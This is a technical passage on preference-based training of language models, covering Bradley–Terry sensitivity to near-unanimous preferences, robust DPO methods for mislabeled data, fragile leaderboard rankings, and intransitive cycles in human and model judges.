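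This is good evidence that IPO's finite target does not raise the quality a developer can reach with careful tuning, but weaker evidence about fragility. Choosing the best of two dozen runs leaves out how badly the others did, and a loss with a finite target could still be less sensitive to poorly chosen settings or too many passes through the data. Benchmarks of general answer quality also give little weight to the pairs on which a single label has made the model far more certain than the judges.

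## How small changes in the data move untested preferences

The size of a near-unanimous preference is hard to measure. The Bradley–Terry model adds score gaps to predict comparisons that nobody made, so a badly measured gap distorts every prediction that includes it. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) work out how far such predictions can move when the preferences behind them change slightly.

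### Inferring one preference from two others

Suppose judges compare A with C and C with B, but never A with B. Let p_AC be the probability that a judge prefers A to C, and define p_CB and p_AB in the same way. The gap from A to B is the gap from A to C plus the gap from C to B, which gives

p_AB = 1 / ( 1 + (1 − p_AC)(1 − p_CB) / (p_AC · p_CB) )

If p_CB stays fixed, the untested preference changes with p_AC at the rate

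∂p_AB/∂p_AC = p_CB(1 − p_CB) / (p_AC + p_CB − 2·p_AC·p_CB − 1)²

At p_AC = 0.99 and p_CB = 0.02, the rate is about 22, so raising p_AC by 0.001 raises p_AB by about 0.022. In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, two models are trained on a dataset that contains these two preferences. Because of randomness in training or different settings, one learns a p_AC of 0.9801 and the other learns 0.9999.

| A over C | Odds | Log-odds | A over B (untested) |
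|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 49 to 1 | 3.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 9.2 | 0.995 |

Under the first model, A and B are equally likely to be preferred, while under the second, A is almost certain to be preferred. Xu and Kankanhalli give this probability as 0.96, and the 2025 conference version repeats the figure, but their formula gives 0.995. The correct value slightly strengthens their point.

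The rate simplifies to p_AB(1 − p_AB) divided by p_AC(1 − p_AC). It is therefore large when A beats C almost always, or almost never, but neither A nor B is nearly certain to beat the other. B's results against C must then be nearly as one-sided, in the same direction. In the example, A beats C 99 percent of the time and B beats C 98 percent, so judges have compared two good answers only with a poor one. The preference between two poor answers is just as sensitive when judges have compared them only with a good one. Developers who pair the best of several sampled answers with the worst, as Qwen2's did, collect comparisons of this kind.

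If p_AC and p_CB were equally likely to take any values between 0 and 1, the rate would exceed 2 in about 7 percent of cases and 10 in about 0.3 percent. Real reward models produce extreme probabilities more often than this assumption implies. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two of them on 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model gave the preferred answer a probability of at least 0.99 in 21 percent of the pairs, and a much smaller model from OpenAssistant did so in 2 percent. Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that the rate can become arbitrarily large in any model that converts score gaps into probabilities through a smooth, symmetric, rising curve, including Thurstone's model.

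### The same change in log-odds

One can object that the sensitivity comes from the choice of scale. In log-odds, the relation is a plain sum with a slope of exactly one:

log-odds(A over B) = log-odds(A over C) + log-odds(C over B)

Moving p_AC from 0.9801 to 0.9999 raises the log-odds of A over C by 5.3. The log-odds of A over B rise by the same amount, so the change is not amplified. The odds of A over C rise from 49:1 to 9,999:1, a large change that looks small as a probability only because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

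Neither the data nor the training loss determines log-odds near certainty very well. For a pair with one label, the loss is 0.02 at a modeled preference of 0.9801 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. Both are tiny compared with the initial 0.69, so training could easily stop at either. A single label can also greatly change an untested preference. Suppose A beats C in 99 of 100 comparisons and C beats B in 2 of 100, so the implied preference for A over B is 0.67. If one of the 99 judges who chose A over C had chosen C instead, it would be 0.50. If A had won all 100, the estimated gap between A and C would be infinite, and A would seem certain to beat B.

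After these 200 comparisons, the untested preference between A and B has an interval of 15 to 96 percent, taking two of the previous section's standard errors on either side. If the judges had compared A with B directly 200 times, the interval would have been about 60 to 73 percent. The 200 comparisons with C give roughly as much information about A and B as three direct comparisons would.

Xu and Kankanhalli also constructed an example with Nvidia's reward model. A user asks about poisoning someone, and the model prefers a short reply that asks why to a long reply with instructions, with probability 0.9993. Adding a sentence to the short reply, in which the assistant doubts whether it wants to tell the user, lowers this to 0.9820. That is a drop of 3.3 in log-odds, which is large for so minor an edit, but it is hard to see in the probabilities because both versions win easily. Against a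 brief but still harmful reply, the original short reply wins with probability 0.95 and the extended one with only 0.44.

They conclude that modeling strong preferences faithfully makes predictions about other pairs less robust, while weakening those preferences distorts them. They suggest that faithful modeling may suit a model trained only to suppress unsafe behavior in a narrow domain, and that weakening may suit a general-purpose model. Developers can also avoid part of this trade-off by asking judges to compare good answers with each other.

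### Dogs, cats and birds

Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether training a language model with DPO produces jumps similar to those in the Bradley–Terry model. They generated questions about which of two animals the model preferred, using dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99 percent of their comparisons. The rate at which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 5 percentage points. No dataset compared the first with the third. Xu and Kankanhalli used all six orders of the animals, in case the model already favored one.

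The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with three random seeds and β = 0.1, then asked the trained model each test question 200 times. The untested preference swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the training data. Zephyr-7B behaved similarly. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, the untested preference moved roughly in proportion to the other preference, as the formula predicts.

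Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some of the large jumps fell outside the region where their theory predicts them. They suspect that existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimization caused these exceptions, and argue that they do not contradict their conclusions. But the exceptions weaken the experiment as a test of the formula. With the first preference at 0.99, the formula predicts an untested preference of 0 when the second animal never beats the third, and 0.84 when it wins 5 percent of the time. Most of the predicted rise therefore lies between the first two datasets in the series, so the formula does not explain large jumps between later ones.

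The KL coefficient β is one possible explanation, and it could produce a large swing even with only two animals. The test measured how often the model named an animal, which is different from the modeled preference σ(βΔ). At the DPO optimum with β = 0.1, labels that favor one animal over another 55 to 45 multiply the model's odds of naming the first rather than the second by (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7.4. A model that started out undecided between the two would then name the first animal 88 percent of the time. If the labels were 45 to 55 instead, it would name the first animal only 12 percent of the time.

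The questions are also separate prompts, so the DPO loss doesn't require "dog" to have the same latent score in a question about dogs and cats as in one about dogs and birds. Any link between the two scores comes from how the network generalizes. The experiment is good evidence that untested choices can change abruptly when the training data contain strong preferences, but weaker evidence that this happens because score gaps add together.

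### Rankings of three or more answers

Xu and Kankanhalli recommend collecting longer rankings instead of pairs. The standard model for rankings, Plackett–Luce, extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer and then of the best of those that remain. Each answer is chosen with probability proportional to its worth. If A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38.

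For any rate M above 1, a provably smaller area of the possible probabilities produces changes faster than M under Plackett–Luce than under Bradley–Terry. For rankings, the area is at most 1/(6M²). With M = 2 this is 0.042, compared with 0.074 for pairs. Longer rankings shrink the area further but cost more to collect.

Comparing the areas directly makes pairs look somewhat worse relative to rankings than they are. The two pairwise probabilities can each take any value between 0 and 1, so their possible combinations fill a square of area 1. The two ranking probabilities can't add up to more than 1, because the rankings are mutually exclusive, so their combinations fill only half that area. As a share of the available area, the upper limit for rankings is 0.083, slightly above the figure for pairs. Plackett–Luce also implies the Bradley–Terry formula for any two answers, so an untested pair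 is equally sensitive to errors in the scores under either model.

A better statistical argument for rankings is that a judge who ranks A, B and C compares A with B directly. In the earlier example, 100 such rankings would give 100 direct verdicts on A and B, while the 200 separate comparisons with C gave only as much information about that pair as about three direct verdicts.

Raheja and Pochhi report a second advantage when annotators have different preferences. Pairwise choices alone cannot identify how those preferences are distributed; doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. Suppose half the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Complete rankings distinguish the two populations, because B never comes first in one and comes first a third of the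 time in the other.

### Training with wrong labels

Mistaken labels also distort untested preferences. Suppose A truly beats C 99 percent of the time and B beats C 98 percent of the time, but a tenth of all labels are reversed at random. The observed win rates become 89.2 and 88.4 percent, and the implied probability that A beats B falls from 0.67 to 0.52. If the errors affect only the comparisons between A and C, that probability falls to 0.14, so the model ranks B above A. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20 to 40 percent of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent.

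*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes DPO-PRO, a method that trains against a pessimistic version of each preference. It needs an estimate q of the share of judges who prefer the first answer. It then shifts q by up to √(ρ·q(1 − q)) in the direction that increases the loss, where ρ sets how pessimistic the method is. With ρ = 0.03, a model that already favors the first answer trains as if a 90 percent preference were 85 percent, and as if any preference weaker than about 59 percent were a tie. But if q is 0 or 1, as it is for a pair with one label, the shift is zero and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. Developers can smooth such labels first, but every pair then gets the same q.

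Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback after mixing in reversed preferences. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answers above the dataset's preferred answers. DrDPO is an earlier robust method.

| Method | No reversals | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
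| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

At 30 percent noise, DPO and DrDPO both score higher than DPO-PRO on this measure, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO does best at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO led only at 60 percent. Reversing 60 percent of preferences makes the worse answer the usual winner. A true preference of 90 percent becomes 42 percent, and no preference is stronger than 60 percent in either direction. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO treats all of these as ties, so its advantage may come from learning almost nothing from misleading data.

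In another experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote scoring rules for a maternal health program in India that must decide whom to phone. With 30 percent reversals, DPO-PRO's win rate was 64 percent, compared with 45 percent for DPO. Without reversals, DPO-PRO reached only 35 percent and DPO 55 percent. Corrupting the data is unlikely to have improved DPO-PRO by 29 points, so these results are probably quite noisy.

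RE-PO instead estimates whether each label is correct. Let η be the annotator's reliability and p the model's current probability for the preference that the annotator reported. The probability that the label is correct is then

w = p·η / ( p·η + (1 − p)(1 − η) )

With η = 0.9, a label gets w = 0.9 if the model assigns the reported preference a probability of 50 percent. If that probability is 1 percent, w falls to 0.08. Training then gives the reported winner a weight of w and the loser a weight of 1 − w, so it mostly reverses a label with a low w. An annotator's reliability is the average w of their labels, and the method updates both the reliability and w during training.

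On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, RE-PO raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 28.5 to 35.5 percent for Mistral-7B and from 40.8 to 44.1 percent for Llama-3-8B. It also improved results with the other three losses that Cao and colleagues tried. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, the gains over DPO were 3.0 and 4.4 points. Mistral's 7-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 depended on setting the initial reliability to 0.9. At 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, its win rate reached only about 31 percent.

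The gains do not carry over to every model. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared RE-PO directly with DPO on seven benchmarks. RE-PO won more than half the comparisons on six of them with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but on only one with Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's own method, which also allows for ties, averaged a 60.5 percent win rate against DPO across all the paper's tests.

Methods like these use the model's current preferences to judge the labels. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could therefore give high confidence to wrong labels. There is also a limit to what any method can infer from one label, which Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) derive in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. Suppose the true score gap is known and a label is as likely to be reversed as not. Even the best possible rule then misjudges whether it was reversed with probability

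1 / (1 + e^|gap|)

A single judge's label has a 40 percent chance of being reversed for a pair on which 60 percent of judges agree, and a 10 percent chance for a pair on which 90 percent agree. Identifying every reversed label among n pairs requires score gaps on the order of log n. For 10,000 pairs, that is a gap of about 9, which means 99.99 percent of judges agree. So wrong labels are easiest to detect on the pairs with the strongest preferences.

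Luo and colleagues reversed 10 to 30 percent of labels in their experiments, and their own method's win rate didn't fall as the errors increased. Even with these errors, the method beat DPO trained on the original labels. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting errors already in the dataset, or from weaker updates on pairs whose labels are unlikely under the model.

### A few votes on a leaderboard

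Researchers can directly measure how much individual comparisons influence a Bradley–Terry ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model comes first. Their main example is Chatbot Arena, which shows users two models' answers to the same prompt and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes.

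Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models, remove the votes that contribute most, and fit the scores again. They use this estimate because trying every subset of votes would take far too long. The second fit is exact, so any change of order they report is real, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also reverse the order.

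| Ranking | Judges | Comparisons removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost those votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected results like these affect the scores most, as they do in reward-model training.

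MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, but it also ranks only six models. Rankings were more sensitive when the scores were close, and the basketball result shows that the problem isn't limited to opinions about text. The test removes the most damaging votes it can find. Removing two at random would almost certainly leave first place unchanged.

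These results concern leaderboards, not the behavior of trained models. A tiny change in a leaderboard's scores can reverse the order of two nearly equal models without making either one better or worse. In preference training, the effect of removing a pair also depends on how the network generalizes. Measuring that effect would require retraining the model without the selected pairs and comparing its answers with those of the original.

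## Measuring cycles in the preferences of people and model judges

Adding the score gap between A and B to the gap between B and C is a sensible way to predict a judge's untested preference between A and C only if the judge's preferences form an order. Judges who prefer A to B and B to C sometimes also prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three choices, so these intransitive cycles limit how well any reward model can describe the judges. Psychologists and statisticians have studied cycles in human choices since at least 1940, and researchers now count them in the choices of language models that judge other models' answers.

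### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Judges don't always make the same choice twice, so the definitions of consistency use probabilities. As before, p_AB is the probability that a judge prefers A to B. Suppose p_AB and p_BC are both at least 1/2. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires

p_AC ≥ 1/2

and strong stochastic transitivity requires

p_AC ≥ max(p_AB, p_BC)

The Bradley–Terry model is stricter than either the weak or the strong condition because it fixes p_AC exactly. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time, the weak condition allows any p_AC of at least 50 percent, the strong condition requires at least 80 percent, and the Bradley–Terry model requires about 90 percent. An observed p_AC of 60 percent would violate the strong condition without creating a cycle, while 40 percent would violate both conditions and create a cycle, because C would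 usually beat A.

Preferences can break the strong condition and still fit a single ranking. In the general form of Thurstone's model, impressions of some answers vary more than impressions of others. Suppose A, B and C have typical scores of 1.5, 1 and 0 and spreads of 3, 0 and 1. A beats B 57 percent of the time and B beats C 84 percent of the time, but A beats C only 68 percent of the time. The weak condition still holds because, in any pair, the answer with the higher typical score wins more than half the time.

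### Error, changing criteria and majority votes

The simplest source of cycles is random error. Suppose a judge compares each of three pairs once, A beats B with the same probability as B beats C, and the Bradley–Terry model holds.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 75% | 90% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

The three choices have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction, so a judge who flips a coin produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model the two directions are equally likely in every row, so a cycle that keeps appearing in the same direction is not random error. Repeating each comparison many times and taking the majority also removes cycles that come from error alone, unless the answers are exactly equal.

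A judge's preferences can also form a cycle even if the judge makes no errors. Suppose a judge picks the shorter of two answers unless the longer one contains at least two more correct facts. Answer A has 7 correct facts in 100 words, B has 8 in 200 words and C has 9 in 300 words. The judge prefers A to B and B to C because they are shorter, but prefers C to A because C has two more correct facts. Psychologists call such a rule a lexicographic semiorder, meaning that the judge considers one quality at a time and ignores small differences in it. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* uses such a rule to show how a model of choice can account for intransitive preferences. Repeating the comparisons would not remove this cycle, because the judge would make the same choices every time.

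Finally, a group's preferences can be cyclic even when no member's are. The standard example, which dates to Condorcet's 1785 work on voting, has three voters.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, and the three majorities form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation back to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

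Preference datasets often resemble this vote, because different annotators label different pairs. If we pick one of the three voters at random to label each pair, the labels form a cycle a third of the time, more often than if we flipped coins. Sorting the labels by voter would remove the cycles, but a reward model that gives each answer one score has to fit the pooled labels.

### Circular triads and the coefficient of consistency

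In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced a measure of a judge's consistency that needs no model of choice. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to language models. The judge compares every pair among n items once, and a circular triad is any three items whose comparisons form a cycle. If w is the number of comparisons an item wins, the number of circular triads is

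T = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ w(w−1)/2

The first term counts all triads. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two, and an item with w wins does so in w(w−1)/2 triads. The sum therefore counts the triads without cycles. The largest possible T is n(n²−1)/24 if n is odd and n(n²−4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

which is 1 for a judge without cycles and 0 for one with as many as possible.

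Suppose a judge compares five answers. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. The answers have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, which give 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 transitive triads out of 10. The other two, BCE and BDE, are circular. Five items can have at most 5 circular triads, so ζ is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

A ζ of 0.6 on five answers is weak evidence that a judge can tell them apart, even though it sounds fairly consistent. A judge choosing at random makes a quarter of all triads circular on average, which is 2.5 out of 10 and gives an average ζ of 0.5. Such a judge scores 0.6 or higher about 47 percent of the time. Longer lists are more informative because the random judge's average ζ is lower, falling to 0.09 with 30 items. For still longer lists, ζ is close to one minus four times the share of circular triads.

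The coefficient measures only consistency, so a judge who always prefers the longer answer scores a perfect 1 if no two answers have the same length.

### Tversky's lotteries

The best-known human evidence comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky had people choose repeatedly between lotteries where a slightly larger prize meant a slightly smaller chance of winning. A person who chooses by prize when the chances are close, and by chance when they clearly differ, follows the same kind of rule as the judge who weighed length against facts. Some participants' majority choices formed the predicted cycles, violating weak stochastic transitivity.

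Tversky attributed variation in people's choices to "inherent variability or momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process." Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober build on this idea in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). They argue that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not show that anyone's preferences are intransitive, because a person may rank the options differently at different moments. Each ranking can be transitive and still combine with the others into a cycle, as the rankings of Condorcet's three voters do.

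There is still a limit on the win rates that changing moods can produce. In any order of three items, at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true. For a person who switches among orders, therefore,

1 ≤ p_AB + p_BC + p_CA ≤ 2

If all three probabilities are 0.6, they add up to 1.8, and the majority choices form a cycle even though the person could have a consistent order at every moment. If all three are 0.8, they add up to 2.4, and no mixture of orders can produce them. Regenwetter and colleagues found that data from many of the studies designed to provoke intransitive choices were consistent with mixtures of transitive orders.

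Their conclusion weakens the case for intransitivity but doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. Birnbaum's (2011) comment on the paper, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts another approach with the paper's method, which assumes that a person draws an order at random for each choice. The assumption matters because win rates don't record which choices a person made together. Someone who follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A two thirds of the time, and the reverse cycle the rest of the time, has win rates of two thirds around the loop. Condorcet's voters produce the same win rates, even though each of them has a transitive order.

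Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have not settled whether people's preferences are intransitive. *Risky decision making* reports that several later studies did not reproduce his pattern of intransitive choices, and that a mixture of transitive preferences could have produced his original data. But in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor review six replications and find that many individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in ways that a model of Tversky's type predicts. These findings can both be true, because either a mixture of transitive preferences or the intransitive preferences Tversky proposed could produce a cycle in someone's majority choices.

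### Annotators of language-model answers

Lotteries with carefully adjusted odds are designed to produce cycles, so they are weak evidence of how often annotators produce cycles when they compare ordinary answers. Measuring that rate requires at least three answers to the same prompt and a label for every pair. A dataset with two answers per prompt can't contain a circular triad, however many people label it.

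*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AlpacaEval's human-labeled data as about 650 questions with two answers each and labels from four annotators. It cites an agreement rate between annotators of only 65.7 percent, where coin flips would give 50 percent. Agreement this low is compatible with many cycles, but it doesn't measure how often they occur, because error, differences in taste and changing criteria all reduce agreement. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) mentions human intransitivity only as a possible limit on how closely model judges can match people. Neither paper gives a cycle rate for human annotators, so neither provides a human baseline for the rates found in model judges.

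### Cycle rates in model judges

Model judges are easier to study than people, because researchers can ask them about every pair. Xu and colleagues took answers from three models to each AlpacaEval instruction and had two now-old models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare them. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the preferences. They did this for four sets of three models, chosen by how far apart the models were on a leaderboard.

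| Models that wrote the answers | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Each clearly better than the next | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly better, the other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close, the third clearly worse | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were about twice as common when all three models were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate hardly changed and was not far below the 25 percent expected from random choice, so its preferences on these answers showed little consistent order.

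Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found intransitive choices in 10.8 percent of samples from UltraFeedback when Llama-3-8B was the judge and 7.6 percent when Llama-3-70B was. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, decide which of two households was more vulnerable to homelessness, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. The models' coefficients of consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so about 2 to 5 percent of triads were circular.

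Both studies tested Llama-3-8B, whose preferences were cyclic in only about 2 to 3 percent of triads in the triage tasks. The studies may have counted cases differently, but the gap between their cycle rates suggests that these rates depend heavily on what the judge is comparing. Households and patients can differ enormously in need, while answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality.

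The triage study suggests that a judge can make many contradictory individual choices and still produce nearly the same overall ranking each time. Pokharel and colleagues ranked everyone twice from separate samples of comparisons and measured the agreement between the two rankings, where 1 means identical. For homeless families, Qwen had the most circular triads but an agreement of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for both Llama and DeepSeek. For the emergency patients, however, all three models had an agreement of about 0.90, so the evidence that Qwen is more repeatable is weak.

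Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they added people to the list. They contrast this with a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores, in which the share falls toward zero because a longer list contains more pairs that are far apart. But their shorter lists were random subsets of the same people. A random subset has the same expected share of circular triads as the full list, whatever process produced the choices, so this result doesn't count against the Bradley–Terry model.

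Yu and colleagues report a much higher figure of 68 percent with Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, but this is the share of answers involved in cycles, not the share of triads that are circular. A few circular triads can involve many answers. In the example with five answers, only 20 percent of the triads are circular, but 80 percent of the answers belong to a cycle, because B beats C, C beats D, D beats E and E beats B. Yu and colleagues also treated a pair as tied if the judge changed its choice when the order of the answers changed, and they linked tied answers in both directions, which makes it easier for answers to fall into the same cyclic group.

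A smaller judge trained on all of Qwen2.5-Max's labels had 64.3 percent of answers in cycles. Removing the roughly 20 percent of labels that conflicted with a consistent ordering reduced that share to 50.5 percent, but raised agreement with human annotators only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent. Most of the judge's disagreement with people must therefore have had other causes.

Averaging over many prompts hides most cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models, but the win rates were still not fully consistent. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, but it won 72 percent. Small discrepancies like this changed the leaderboard. When the researchers ranked the models by their win rate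 against a single opponent, using each model in turn as that opponent, only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank throughout. Preference training benefits less from such averaging because it uses choices between individual answers.

### Close answers and position bias

Random error explains part of the increase in cycles for close answers. In the table of Bradley–Terry probabilities, the chance of a cycle rises from 2 to 22 percent as preferences weaken from 90 to 60 percent. Occasional mistakes between nearly equal answers are also easy to make and hard to detect.

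Model judges add to the problem by rarely rating two answers as equally good. Tripathi and colleagues constructed pairs in which both answers followed all the formatting instructions, and asked judges to consider only those instructions. When four models compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in 2 to 7 percent of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. When the same models scored each answer separately, they gave equal scores in 85 to 93 percent of cases.

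If the instructions don't separate two answers, a judge has to choose on some other basis. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing answer in a pair to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. This reversed about 35 percent of direct comparisons, but only about 9 percent of the preferences derived from separate scores. A judge might choose one answer for its confidence and another for its length, which can produce cycles even if the judge repeats every choice exactly. A single set of separate scores can't produce a cycle, because numbers have an order, but it often leaves answers tied.

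Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that always picks the first answer will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the prompts show the pairs in those orders. If the order of each pair is chosen at random, this judge produces a cycle a quarter of the time, the same rate as a judge that flips a coin.

Xu and colleagues found that position affected at least one of the three comparisons for more than 96 percent of instructions when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. GPT-4-Turbo was much less affected, and its cycles became more common as its position bias increased. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, instead of using one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17 to 44 percent but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. When the two orders give opposite verdicts, the average is close to 50 percent, so a tiny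 difference determines the winner.

Some cycles remained even for instructions on which presentation order never changed GPT-4-Turbo's choices, so position bias cannot be the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more cycles. Allowing ties also led to more cycles, as Yu and colleagues found too. This may be partly because ties create new ways to be inconsistent, such as judging A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C.

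### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues asked whether a language model's cycles could arise the same way Condorcet's do. A model learns from text by millions of people and often from the judgments of many annotators, so its choices might combine several orderings that are each consistent. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each: which joke is funnier, which person a driverless car should sacrifice, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

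The researchers first measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with the shortfall in choices simulated from a single ranking with random error. The shortfall was larger than random error could explain in nearly every case, even with the prompt and the order held fixed. But with so many repeated choices, a very small excess can be statistically significant. The excess averaged about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the driverless-car task, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

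Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the violations. Their test supports a narrower claim, because the simulated ranking assumes that errors depend only on the distance between two items. As the example with unequal spreads showed, judgments based on one ranking can violate the strong condition if they vary more for some items than for others. Cycles are harder to reconcile with one ranking. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

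They then fitted a model with up to five orderings:

p_AB = Σ_k π_k · [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(s_Ak − s_Bk) ]

For each choice, the language model uses ordering k with probability π_k. It then chooses by a fair coin flip with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's scores. Condorcet's voters correspond to three orderings, each with π_k = 1/3 and very large score gaps.

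Chawla and colleagues also fitted this model to human votes on the driverless-car task and found three orderings. The largest, with a weight of 59 percent, protected children and pregnant women. The second, with 26 percent, protected doctors and executives, and the third had a weight of 15 percent. These orderings may belong to different voters, since the votes came from many people. Gemma 4 31B's choices fitted a single ordering that resembled the largest human one and was unrelated to the third.

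On factual questions, the orderings seem to reflect confusion rather than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in the most common one. Triads that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for all triads in that task.

To check that the extra orderings were not fitting noise, the researchers withheld all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ordering did. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and the driverless-car task, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the models having close to one ordering on those two tasks, but their own estimates show more than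 one for most models.

The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. It found only one ordering for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, although the excess shortfall there was about 8 percentage points, among the largest in the study. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from errors correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

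## What a single score does with cycles and disagreeing annotators

A reward model can still train on cyclic preferences, but the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified for them because no choice of its parameters reproduces the true preference probabilities. The learned scores then depend partly on which comparisons the developers happened to collect.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss is the same as minimizing

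Σ q · KL( ω ‖ σ(score gap) )

The sum runs over all pairs of answers. For each pair, q is its share of all comparisons, ω is the true probability that judges prefer the first answer, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's prediction is from ω. Training therefore finds the score model closest to the data, and a pair that judges compare ten times as often counts ten times as much. If some set of scores fits every ω exactly, training finds those scores whatever the values of q, so the weights matter only when the model is misspecified.

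When the loss is minimized, the scores predict as many wins for each answer as it actually won, as in Bradley's test of roast pork. The scores depend on the results only through these win totals, so two datasets with the same pairs and the same totals produce the same scores, even if only one contains cycles.

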